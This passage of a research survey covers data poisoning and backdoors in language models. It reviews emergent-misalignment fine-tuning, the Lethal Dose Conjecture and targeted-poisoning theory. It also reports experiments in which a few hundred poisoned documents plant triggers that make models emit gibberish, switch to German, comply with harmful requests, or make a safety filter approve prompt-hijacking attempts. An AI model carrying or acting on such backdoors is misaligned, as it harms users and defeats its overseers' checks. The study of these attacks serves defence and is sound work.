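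For language models, Halder and colleagues offer only an argument that something similar happens. Training quickly learns the combinations of parameters that strongly affect the loss and much more slowly learns those that affect it weakly. Stopping after a limited time leaves the weak combinations mostly unlearned, which works like a cap. Further training recovers more of what the clean data can teach but also gives the poison more influence. If weak combinations are common enough, balancing the two effects gives a fractional exponent. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found a great many weak combinations, distributed roughly as the argument requires. They acknowledge that several of their other assumptions have no experimental support yet.

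The derivation and the fitted curves also treat training time differently. The fractional exponent appears in the derivation when training time grows as the poisoned share shrinks, but each fitted curve compares models trained on about the same number of tokens. At a fixed training time, the formula is the sum of a term in *ε* and a term in *ε*². If both terms add damage, a power law fitted to that sum would have an exponent between 1 and 2. That could describe the larger models, but not the smaller ones, whose exponents are below 1.

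The runs also don't isolate the effect of scarcity, because model size and the amount of data changed together. The smallest model had about 64 tokens per parameter and the one with 774 million parameters about 21. The largest had 31, since its listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens is about twice what the paper's own formula gives. The larger models had higher exponents even though they had less data per parameter, whereas the regression result would suggest lower exponents if raw parameter counts were the right measure. Halder and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have more data relative to their effective number of parameters, which is possible but hard to check without varying the amount of clean data at one model size.

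A smooth curve also leaves out training runs that fail outright. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) examines these failures by adding random tokens to part of the text used for Meta's Llama 4 models. The set of tokens the noise was drawn from had almost no effect on whether the loss diverged.

### Bad examples in fine-tuning

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Studies of fine-tuning instead look for a share of bad examples at which the model's behavior changes. Many study emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security holes, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations, even without a trigger.

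In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad answers. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Such answers appeared once subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the set (1,500 examples), or once insecure code made up 75% (4,500 examples). Because every set was the same size, the experiment can't show whether the number of bad examples or their share determined when these answers appeared.

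Wang and colleagues tracked a pattern of activity inside the model that is strongest on text spoken by morally questionable characters. This activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples (300) were bad, while the model still passed the test. The researchers warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since other poisoning attacks have worked with much smaller fractions.

The threshold depends heavily on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when they instructed the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment appeared at 5%. The threshold would therefore be above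 90% on the first test but 5% or lower on the second.

The local share probably explains part of this. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so 75% of all examples and 75% of coding examples were bad. Dubiński and colleagues diluted it with chat, which left nearly all the coding examples bad at any overall share. A model can fit the chat-diluted data by behaving badly only when a request looks like programming, which makes the request's format an unintended trigger. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip.

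In the programming format, average misalignment across all questions rose with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined.

Training length matters here as it does in pretraining. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. With GPT-4o, cutting it to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. The same share of bad examples can therefore exceed the threshold in a long run but not in a short one.

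Model size also seems to matter. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

Even with the model and training fixed, some bad examples do more harm than others, and the poisoned share doesn't capture this difference. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to emergent misalignment. Which examples are harmful is broadly consistent across models, but the most influential ones vary with model family and size. Two datasets with 25% bad advice could therefore have quite different effects on the same model, and the one that damages one model more may not be the one that damages another more.

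## How many poisoned examples a task can tolerate

Fine-tuning experiments can show how much poison it takes to change a particular model under a particular training method, but not whether a better method would have withstood it. Learning theorists ask how much poison would defeat every method. For targeted attacks, the answer depends on how many clean examples are needed to learn the task.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

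Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a simple rule. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to answer a question accurately. According to the conjecture, no defense can then tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. (This *n* is the number a task requires, not the sample size it stood for in the formulas for means and medians.)

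If a task requires 500 examples, a training set of 50,000 can tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned ones, and a training set of 1,000 about two. Both are 0.2% of the data, because *N*/*n* poisoned examples out of *N* is always 1/*n*. Shrinking the dataset therefore lowers the tolerable count but not the share. A harder task lowers both. If it requires 5,000 examples, the set of 50,000 can tolerate only about ten, or 0.02%.

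The intuition comes from drawing a small sample. If 100 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, a random sample of 500 contains one poisoned example on average and has only a 37% chance of containing none. If 500 examples are barely enough to learn the task, even one poisoned example may be too many. A defense that trains separate models on 100 groups of 500 and lets them vote can withstand on the order of 100 poisoned examples, so the conjecture implies that this defense is close to the best possible.

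The formal version of the conjecture concerns one input at a time. The attacker knows the clean distribution, can add and remove examples, and succeeds by reducing the learner's accuracy to chance, which is 10% with ten labels. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, such as a model that always answers "cat", because poisoning cannot affect them.

Treating inputs separately makes the rule useful for subjects with few clean documents. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of a million concern a certain village, and a learner has to see five of them to answer questions about it. Finding five would take about 50,000 random documents, so the tolerable dose is about 1,000,000/50,000, or 20 poisoned documents. If only ten documents concern the village, the dose falls to about two. In both cases the dose equals the number of documents about the village divided by the number the learner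 needs, regardless of the size of the corpus.

### Where the rule holds and where it fails

Wang and colleagues prove the rule for a task in which *k* inputs match *k* labels one to one. For example, a warehouse has 100 kinds of parts, each with its own shelf code, and each training example shows a random part with its code. Any given part has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100 examples and a 5% chance of not appearing in the first 300. The number of examples a learner needs is therefore proportional to *k*.

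To make the model give the wrong shelf for one part, the attacker swaps that part's code with another part's code throughout the data. The result looks exactly like clean data from a warehouse where those two shelves are swapped, so no method can detect the change. The swap changes 2*N*/*k* examples on average. For *k* = 100, that is 1,000 examples in a set of 50,000 and 20 in a set of 1,000.

The rule also holds for pure memorization, where the inputs have nothing in common, as when matching names to telephone numbers. With 1,000 names, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples. An attacker targeting one name deletes every example of it, which takes about 50 deletions in a set of 50,000 examples and an average of one in a set of 1,000.

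Their third case is less convincing. The examples of each class form a bell-curve cloud, and the right label for an input is the class with the nearest center. The attacker shifts the second-nearest class toward the input until its center is the nearest. If this requires altering a fraction Δ of that class, the attacker must poison about Δ/*k* of all the data. Wang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least on the order of *k*/Δ clean examples. The conjecture requires that this many also be enough, but the learner needs more when the clouds overlap heavily.

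Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the learner has to name the likelier side. Counting heads takes about 4,100 tosses to give the right answer 90% of the time, so with a million tosses *N*/*n* is about 240. But a million tosses contain about 510,000 heads. If an attacker turns 9,000 of them into tails, about 501,000 remain, and heads will still almost always be ahead. Counting therefore tolerates more than 35 times as many poisoned examples as the supposed limit of *N*/*n*.

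With a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time and enough tosses, the factor is over 300. The number of clean tosses required grows with the square of the difficulty, while the share an attacker must change shrinks only in proportion to it, so no constant factor can make the rule hold. The conjecture as formally stated covers such noisy tasks, and it is false for them. The rule is much more credible when clean labels are always right.

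Its practical advice, to look for learners that need less data, has some experimental support. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, Wang and colleagues added altered copies of the photos during training. Models then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and a voting defense provably withstood roughly twice as many poisoned examples. On German traffic signs, the models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the defense withstood more than three times as many poisoned examples. These results show that a defense can improve with data efficiency, but they don't rule out a better kind of defense.

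### Attacks on one question at a time

In a related body of theory, the attacker may change up to a share *η* of the training set. It sees the clean training set and the test input before making its changes, and the learner then trains on the result. The error is the fraction of test inputs on which the attack succeeds when the attacker starts again from the clean data for each one. If the error is 10%, a single poisoned dataset may therefore spoil fewer than 10% of all answers.

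The achievable error depends on the set of rules the learner chooses from. A set of rules shatters a group of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs yes or no, some rule gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension *d* is the size of the largest group the rules can shatter. Rules of the form "yes above a cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can label a lower number yes and a higher one no. A lookup table with 100 independent yes-or-no entries has a VC dimension of 100.

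*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that when one of the rules fits the clean data perfectly, the best error a learner can guarantee is proportional to *dη*. That error is at most 42*dη* and, for the hardest distribution, at least the smaller of *dη*/32 and 1%. These constants differ by a factor of more than 1,300, so the result shows how the error scales but doesn't predict its size.

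The hardest distribution has one common input and *d* − 1 rare ones, each with probability *η*/2. Suppose there are 100 rare inputs, the attacker can change 0.1% of the data (*η* = 0.001), and the training set has 100,000 examples. Each rare input then has about 50 examples, and the attacker can change 100. The attacker can therefore relabel every example of whichever rare input appears in the test. The learner may then see the same data whether the true label is yes or no, so it can only guess. Rare inputs make up 5% of the test, so the error is at least 2.5%.

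An attacker who doesn't know the test input has to spread the same 100 changes across all the inputs the model might receive. In this example, those changes can relabel about two of the 100 rare inputs. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives the lowest achievable error against such an attacker as about *η*/2 when *η* is small, or 0.05% here. The VC dimension doesn't change this error, but it does affect how many examples the learner needs to reach it.

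### Many coins and little evidence on each

Often no rule fits the clean data perfectly, because identical inputs can have different labels. Theorists then measure excess error, the error beyond that of the best available rule on clean data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best achievable excess error is on the order of √(*dη*), ignoring logarithmic factors.

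The proof uses *d* coins, each with its own unknown bias. The learner sees a record of past tosses and has to predict one more toss of a randomly chosen coin. Suppose the record has 10,000 tosses of 100 coins, or about 100 tosses per coin. An attacker who edits 50 entries changes 0.5% of the data, but that can be half of the evidence on one coin. Changing just 11 heads to tails can reverse the majority for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, because its record will have about 60 heads and 40 tails. If all 10,000 tosses came from that coin, the same reversal would take about 1,000 edits.

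In general, each coin has about *N*/*d* tosses and the attacker can edit *ηN* tosses in total, so by targeting one coin the attacker can edit a fraction *dη* of its tosses. With 50 edits, that fraction is one half, which is too high for the theorem to guarantee the learner anything.

The square root comes from cases where heads and tails are nearly equal. If the learner always predicts whichever side came up more often, an attacker who knows how the test toss landed can change enough recorded tosses to give the other side the majority. For 10,000 tosses of one fair coin, 100 edits are nearly always enough, and they raise the error from 50% to almost 100%. A learner can protect itself by answering partly at random. Its probability of predicting heads then climbs gradually from 0 to 1 as the recorded share of heads rises through a range of width *w* around one half.

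The attacker can then shift that probability by only about *η*/*w*. But even without an attack, the learner sometimes predicts the less likely side, which adds about *w* to its error. The two amounts are equal when *w* = √*η*, so the excess error for one coin is about √*η*. With *d* coins, the local share *dη* replaces *η*. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that a learner without randomness can't do similarly well. Chornomaz and colleagues found that the random choices don't have to be secret.

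For *d* = 100, and with constants and logarithms left out, the two rates give:

| Share the attacker can change | Local share | Error with a perfect rule | Excess error with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |

Reducing the amount of poisoned data by a factor of 100 reduces the error by a factor of 100 when some rule can label every clean example correctly, but only by a factor of 10 when the labels are noisy.

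The best error a learner can guarantee from *N* clean examples is about *d*/*N* when a perfect rule exists, and the best excess error is about √(*d*/*N*) when labels are noisy. Replacing *N* with 1/*η* gives the rates for poisoned data. So in the worst case, when an attacker can change 1% of the data, even a million examples give the best learner roughly the same guarantee as 100 clean ones.

That worst case requires that one coin's bias give no information about another's, which Chornomaz and colleagues ensure by drawing each bias independently. Real subjects are usually related. If a learner can infer something about one village from documents about its neighbors, the attacker may have to outweigh that evidence as well as the documents about the village itself.

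### When the poisoned share shrinks toward zero

In these formulas, a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harmless as the dataset grows, because *η* falls toward zero. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, had already proved this for any learnable set of rules that contains a perfect one. The number of poisoned examples may even grow with the dataset, as long as it grows more slowly, for example as √*N*.

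In one simple defense, the learner trains only on √(*N*/*m*) examples picked at random, where *N* is the number of training examples and *m* is the number the attacker can change. The chance that any of the picked examples is poisoned is at most about √(*m*/*N*).

| Training set | Poisoned examples | Examples the learner uses | Chance of including poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 63 | 1.6% |
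| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 32 | about 6 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 2 | 50% |

A learner with unlimited data can discard nearly all of it and still have enough, but one with 1,000 examples would have to learn the task from a handful. The defense also works only if the attacker doesn't know which examples the learner will pick, though Gao and colleagues have a second defense, based on voting, that doesn't need this secrecy.

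If the poisoned share instead stays constant as the dataset grows, however small it is, an attacker can push the error on chosen targets toward 100%. The proof uses points on two circles in space, one labeled yes and the other no, which a plane through the origin separates perfectly. The attacker reverses the labels on a short arc around the target and on the matching arc of the other circle. Any learner that would become arbitrarily accurate with enough clean data will eventually learn the false labels too, and the attack works for almost any target.

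This result is compatible with the guarantee of 42*dη* because the two apply to different learners. The VC dimension here is 3, so under the guarantee an attacker who can change 0.01% of the data can cause an error of at most about 1.3%. But the guarantee is for a learner that is given the attacker's budget and is designed to limit how much it learns from fine detail. The learners in the more pessimistic result keep improving as clean data grow because they can pick up small patterns, and this ability also lets them learn the attacker's false pattern.

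### An attack that changes about √*N* examples

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that an attack can succeed with a shrinking share if the learner already has some chance of making the mistake. Here "chance" refers to the random selection of training data. Suppose that a fraction *a* of all clean training sets of size *N* would lead the learner to misclassify a chosen input. By replacing at most

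√(*N* × ln(1/(*ab*)))

examples, an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct answer to *b*. Every replacement has a correct label.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of large random samples to lie close together. Among sequences of 10,000 fair coin tosses, 1% have at least 5,116 heads and 90% have at least 4,936, so changing at most 180 tosses can move any sequence in that 90% into the 1%. Similarly, if 1% of training sets cause a particular mistake, most of the others can be turned into one that does by replacing a few times √*N* examples.

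To raise the chance of an error from 1% to 90%, the formula gives:

| Training set | Replacements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 83 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 263 | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,628 | 0.26% |

When there is less clean data, this attack needs fewer poisoned examples, but they must make up a larger share of the data. A small training set may also make the initial mistake more likely, which would further reduce the number needed.

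The theorem's conditions are demanding. The clean examples must be independent draws, and the attacker must see all of them and the target. The learner must be deterministic, which for ordinary neural network training means fixing every random choice in advance. The theorem also proves only that suitable replacements exist and gives no practical way to find them.

This attack is consistent with the defenses of Gao and colleagues because the number of replacements it needs depends on the learner's initial chance of error. If that chance is *e*^(−100) on a given input, the formula gives about 1,000 replacements in a set of 10,000 instead of 263. If the chance of error falls exponentially as data grow, the number of replacements grows in proportion to *N*, so the attacker again needs to replace a fixed share of the training set.

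### What a fixed-count attack would refute

Even if 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in an ordinarily trained model regardless of the training set's size, that wouldn't refute the Lethal Dose Conjecture. The conjecture limits how many poisoned examples the best defense can withstand, and a particular model may fail with far fewer. Refuting it requires a defense that withstands far more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples, as counting heads does. The lower bounds on error and the √*N* theorem would also still hold, since an attack that needs fewer poisoned examples doesn't rule out one that uses more.

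Gao and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, some learner will answer nearly all test inputs correctly once the training set is large enough. An attack that defeats ordinary training with 250 examples doesn't contradict this, since it would have to defeat every possible learner under their assumptions, and ordinary training doesn't discard most of its data or combine separately trained models by vote. Such an attack would refute only the claim that an attacker always needs a fixed share of the data, which none of these theorems imply.

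Ordinary learners can be considerably less robust to poisoning than the best possible learner. Many choose the rule with the fewest errors on the training set. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that an attacker who corrupts slightly more than 5% of the data can make such a learner wrong on 10% of inputs, by concentrating the corrupted examples in selected regions so that they outnumber the clean ones there. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, more accurate methods such as convolutional neural networks were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and two common ways of discouraging memorization didn't help. For someone who has already chosen a model, a bound for that model is more useful than one for the best possible learner. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes such upper and lower bounds for label changes,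 one test input at a time.

Backdoors fall outside the guarantees for another reason. In the theorems, test inputs come from the same source as the clean data. A made-up trigger phrase never occurs there, so mistakes on prompts with the trigger don't count toward the error. As with the made-up word in the house listings, the clean data contain no evidence about the trigger, however large the training set.

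The guarantees also assume that *d* stays the same as data grow, but developers usually train larger models on larger datasets. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of parameters. Since *η* is *m*/*N*, *dη* equals *m* × *d*/*N*. If *d* grows in proportion to *N*, *d*/*N* is constant and the bound depends only on the number of poisoned examples. At 20 tokens per parameter and hundreds of tokens per document, a model has more parameters than training documents. A single poisoned document then pushes the bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing for such models at any size.

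## Experiments that hold the poisoned count fixed while clean data grow

Researchers had planted backdoors with modest numbers of poisoned examples before anyone tested whether the number of those examples or their share of the training data mattered. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on ten classification tasks with about 500 examples each. They tried to make the models classify any text containing the phrase "James Bond" as positive. With 100 poisoned examples that carried false labels, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the phrase. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

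Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data. Their 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training set, so the result is equally consistent with the attack depending on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. Training also took ten passes through the data, and after only two, the false-label attack worked on 21.4% of the texts.

In another of their experiments, the phrase was meant to spoil the model's work on every kind of task. The attacker always used 756 poisoned examples, but their effect depended heavily on how many training tasks they came from. When they all came from two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered the model's score on new tasks by 10.6 points. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points, because inserting a name can change the right answer. When the poisoned examples came from 36 tasks, the loss was 43 to 46 points.

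### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published experiments that did vary the amount of clean data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

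The researchers took this attack from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. They had each model continue 300 text excerpts, once with the trigger at the end of the excerpt and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity here measures how random the model's own output is, not how well it predicts clean text. A gap of more than 50 indicates a successful attack.

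The table shows the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter with 250 poisoned documents. The gaps are approximate values from Anthropic's published charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Perplexity gap late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
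| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents and on none with 100. The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than 20 times as high as the largest model's.

Zhang and colleagues had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model here, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at Souly and colleagues' average length of 1,680 tokens.

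The minimum number of poisoned documents for this attack probably lies between 100 and 250, but Souly and colleagues tested no count in between. They scattered the poisoned documents at random, so about half of them had appeared by the midpoint of training. With 250 documents, the gap began to widen after 45% to 75% of training, or roughly 110 to 190 documents. With 500, the steep rise came between about 25% and 55%, or roughly 125 to 275 documents. A run with only 100 documents therefore ends shortly before the point where the others start to change.

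Using 500 poisoned documents instead of 250 had little additional effect. Models of all four sizes finished with a gap of about 355 to 460, no larger than most of the gaps with 250.

### Clean data and model size

In the table, the models get larger as the clean data grow, so two effects could be canceling each other out. More clean text might dilute the poison, while a larger model might learn the backdoor from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Bowen and colleagues had already found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

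A later experiment shows that model size can have a strong effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. They planted a harmful action by an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), which is a more complicated behavior than producing gibberish. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompts on which at least one attempt produced the action. With one of their triggers, the share of such prompts was 13% at 600 million parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. If size also helps a model learn to produce gibberish, the constant count in the table could conceal some dilution by clean data.

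Souly and colleagues tested whether clean text dilutes the poison by also training their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. For the model with 600 million parameters, the perplexity gap widened after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the training set had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. For the model with 2 billion parameters, it widened after roughly 100 to 200 poisoned documents, whether the training set had 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens.

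These runs rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the clean data. If a model needed 150 poisoned documents at 6 billion tokens, it would need 600 at 24 billion, and even the runs with 500 would have failed. Growth with the square root of the clean data also looks unlikely, since it would raise the requirement from 150 to 300, and the runs with 250 succeeded. Slower growth is harder to exclude, because an increase from 150 to 180 documents would be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs that differed only in their random choices.

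For a model of fixed size, the evidence for a fixed count covers a fourfold range of clean data. Over the wider range, the evidence applies to developers who enlarge the model and the training set together, as most do. These pretraining runs did not test what happens when someone keeps a small model and trains it on 20 times as much text.

### A model that switches to German

Producing gibberish is a crude behavior, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. To save money, they resumed training an existing model instead of pretraining new ones. They chose the version with 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published copies saved during training. They started from the copy saved halfway through training and included some sequences in which the 300 tokens after the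 trigger were in German.

Training continued for 300 more steps of 1,024 sequences each, about 307,000 sequences in total, and the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5% across runs. At 5%, a model has seen 300 poisoned sequences after about six steps. At 0.1%, it needs nearly all 300 steps to see that many, and it sees about 50 times as much clean text. Attack success rates were still similar at equal poisoned counts, although the model needed more poisoned sequences when many of them fell in the same step.

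Souly and colleagues also tested whether more clean training beforehand makes a model harder to poison. They took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's original 143,000-step training run, then trained each one only on poisoned sequences, at the same learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after about four of these poisoned steps, so quadrupling the earlier clean training made no visible difference.

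Four fully poisoned steps contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, many times more than 250. Packing the poison together probably accounts for part of the difference, and the tests also differ in the behavior they target and how they measure success. In both the gibberish and the German tests, the required count stayed constant as clean data grew, but the count differed between the two.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

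The smallest pretraining set in these experiments had 6 billion tokens, which is not scarce by ordinary standards. The fine-tuning experiments are much closer to what someone with little data faces.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when they contained the trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Each training set mixed poisoned examples with harmless instructions and with contrast examples, meaning clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger and the unwanted behavior. Here the contrast examples were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. With 30 poisoned examples, the smallest and largest sets looked like this:

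| Kind of example | Set of 1,000 | Set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with trigger, answered (poisoned) | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful request without trigger, refused (contrast) | 30 | 30 |
| Harmless instruction | 940 | 99,940 |

The researchers ran each combination five times, and the model went through the training set once per run. The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even though the largest sets were 100 times the size of the smallest. Lowering the learning rate gradually during training, as many developers do, gave similar results.

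The backdoor also responded mainly to its exact trigger. A model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it. When the requests contained a similar-looking phrase instead, the model refused 93%.

The decline in the model's general abilities would have given a developer no reason to suspect poison. Its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75% afterward, but the accuracy of a model fine-tuned without any poison fell further, to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute some of the decline to the question format, since the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions.

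They then repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the attack required more poisoned examples than it had on Llama. The reason is unclear, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains a model.

They also taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German after the trigger. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. They ran most of the tests on the largest set only once because of their cost, so they could easily have missed a moderate increase in the number of poisoned examples needed, for example from 55 to 75.

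The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In sets of 1,000, Souly and colleagues raised it by a factor of 16, and the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Llama showed the same tendency. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the success rate of their false-label attack fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, though ordinary accuracy also fell by 8 points. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore depends partly on the developer's settings, and a count from one experiment can be off by a factor of four or more for someone who trains differently.

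### The fitted formulas

Souly and colleagues summarized the results with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple equation that fits the data. For Llama, with *m* poisoned examples in a set of *N*, it found

success = 0.86 × *N*^(−0.86^*m*)

The first 0.86 is a ceiling on the success rate, and the second sets how much each poisoned example contributes. Without poison, the exponent of *N* is −1, so the success rate is 0.86/*N*, which is practically zero. Each poisoned example brings the exponent 14% closer to zero, and as it approaches zero, the success rate approaches 86%.

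For a success rate of 80%, dividing by 0.86 and taking logarithms gives

0.86^*m* = 0.0723 / ln *N*

For a set of 1,000 examples, ln *N* is 6.9 and the right-hand side is 0.0105, so *m* is about 30, or 3% of the data. For a set of 100,000, ln *N* is 11.5 and the right-hand side is 0.0063, so *m* is about 34, or 0.034% of the data. Increasing the data a hundredfold therefore raises *m* by fewer than four examples.

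The formula gives these success rates for other counts:

| Poisoned examples | Set of 1,000 | Set of 10,000 | Set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Clean data dilute the poison when there are very few poisoned examples. With 10 poisoned examples, the attack is almost three times as likely to work in the smallest set as in the largest. But the attacker can make up for this by adding a few more, and at 40 the difference almost disappears.

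By the formula, an attacker would need about 31 poisoned examples if the fine-tuning set had 3,000 examples, and about 33 if it had 30,000. Buying the extra 27,000 examples would therefore give almost no protection against this attack, even though the poisoned share needed would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

Shrinking the dataset only slightly reduces the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Extrapolated to a set of 100 examples, well outside the tested range, the formula still gives about 28 poisoned examples, more than a quarter of the data. An attacker who can contribute only a small share of a small dataset may therefore be unable to reach the required count.

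The formula for the German test on GPT-3.5-Turbo is less reliable:

success = (2/*N*)^(0.9^*m*)

The equation gives 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 37 in a set of 100,000. The measured success rate passed 80% only between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, a large discrepancy for an equation with a reported average error of less than one percentage point. Rounding could explain it, because the equation gives the base of the exponent to a single digit. If the unrounded value were 0.94 instead of 0.9, the equation would give about 54 and 63. The measured range is safer to use than the equation's estimates.

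Souly and colleagues warn that other equations might fit about as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. They had asked for equations that include dataset size, so the slight increase from 30 to 34 may be partly due to the method. The equation for the Pythia checkpoint experiment doesn't include dataset size.

### Which clean examples were added

In the Llama experiments, every set had as many contrast examples as poisoned ones, so half of the harmful requests were always poisoned (a local share of 50%). Enlarging the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples added only harmless instructions, which probably teach a model little about how to treat harmful requests. If the local share determines success, we would expect the same flat result.

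The local share can't fully explain the success rate, which rose with the number of poisoned examples while that share stayed at 50%. But the experiment doesn't show whether 30 poisoned examples would still work if the data contained 3,000 refusals of harmful requests instead of 30. Developers add such refusals when they add safety data to a fine-tuning set.

The German test on GPT-3.5-Turbo provides better evidence on this point. All the clean examples were English questions with English answers, and the poisoned ones were similar questions with the trigger added and the answer in German, so every clean example served as a contrast example. The number of clean examples grew about a hundredfold, and 90 poisoned examples were still enough.

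The gibberish test was similar. Its poisoned documents began like ordinary text, and the model also trained on billions of tokens of clean text that showed how ordinary text continues. Having many contrast examples did not prevent either backdoor. They might still prevent a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because they would then reinforce the refusal that the attacker is trying to overcome.

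### Later tests of a fixed count

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of poison. They added a trigger word to harmful requests and used the single word "Sure" as the answer, so the training data contained no harmful answers. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, began to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger once about 50 examples were poisoned. That is 5% of the smallest set and 0.5% of the largest.

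Tan and colleagues also matched each poisoned example with a refused harmful request, so their experiment has the same limitation as Souly and colleagues' Llama tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to reply "Sure" to the trigger but tended to stop there, so an attacker who wanted the harmful answer would mostly have failed.

A smaller experiment gives an idea of what happens when data are really scarce. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a filter to recognize prompts that try to hijack a language model, using a public dataset of only 546 examples. The backdoor made the filter approve any prompt that contained the trigger. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate rose steeply within a narrow range:

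| Poisoned examples | Share of the training set | Success rate |
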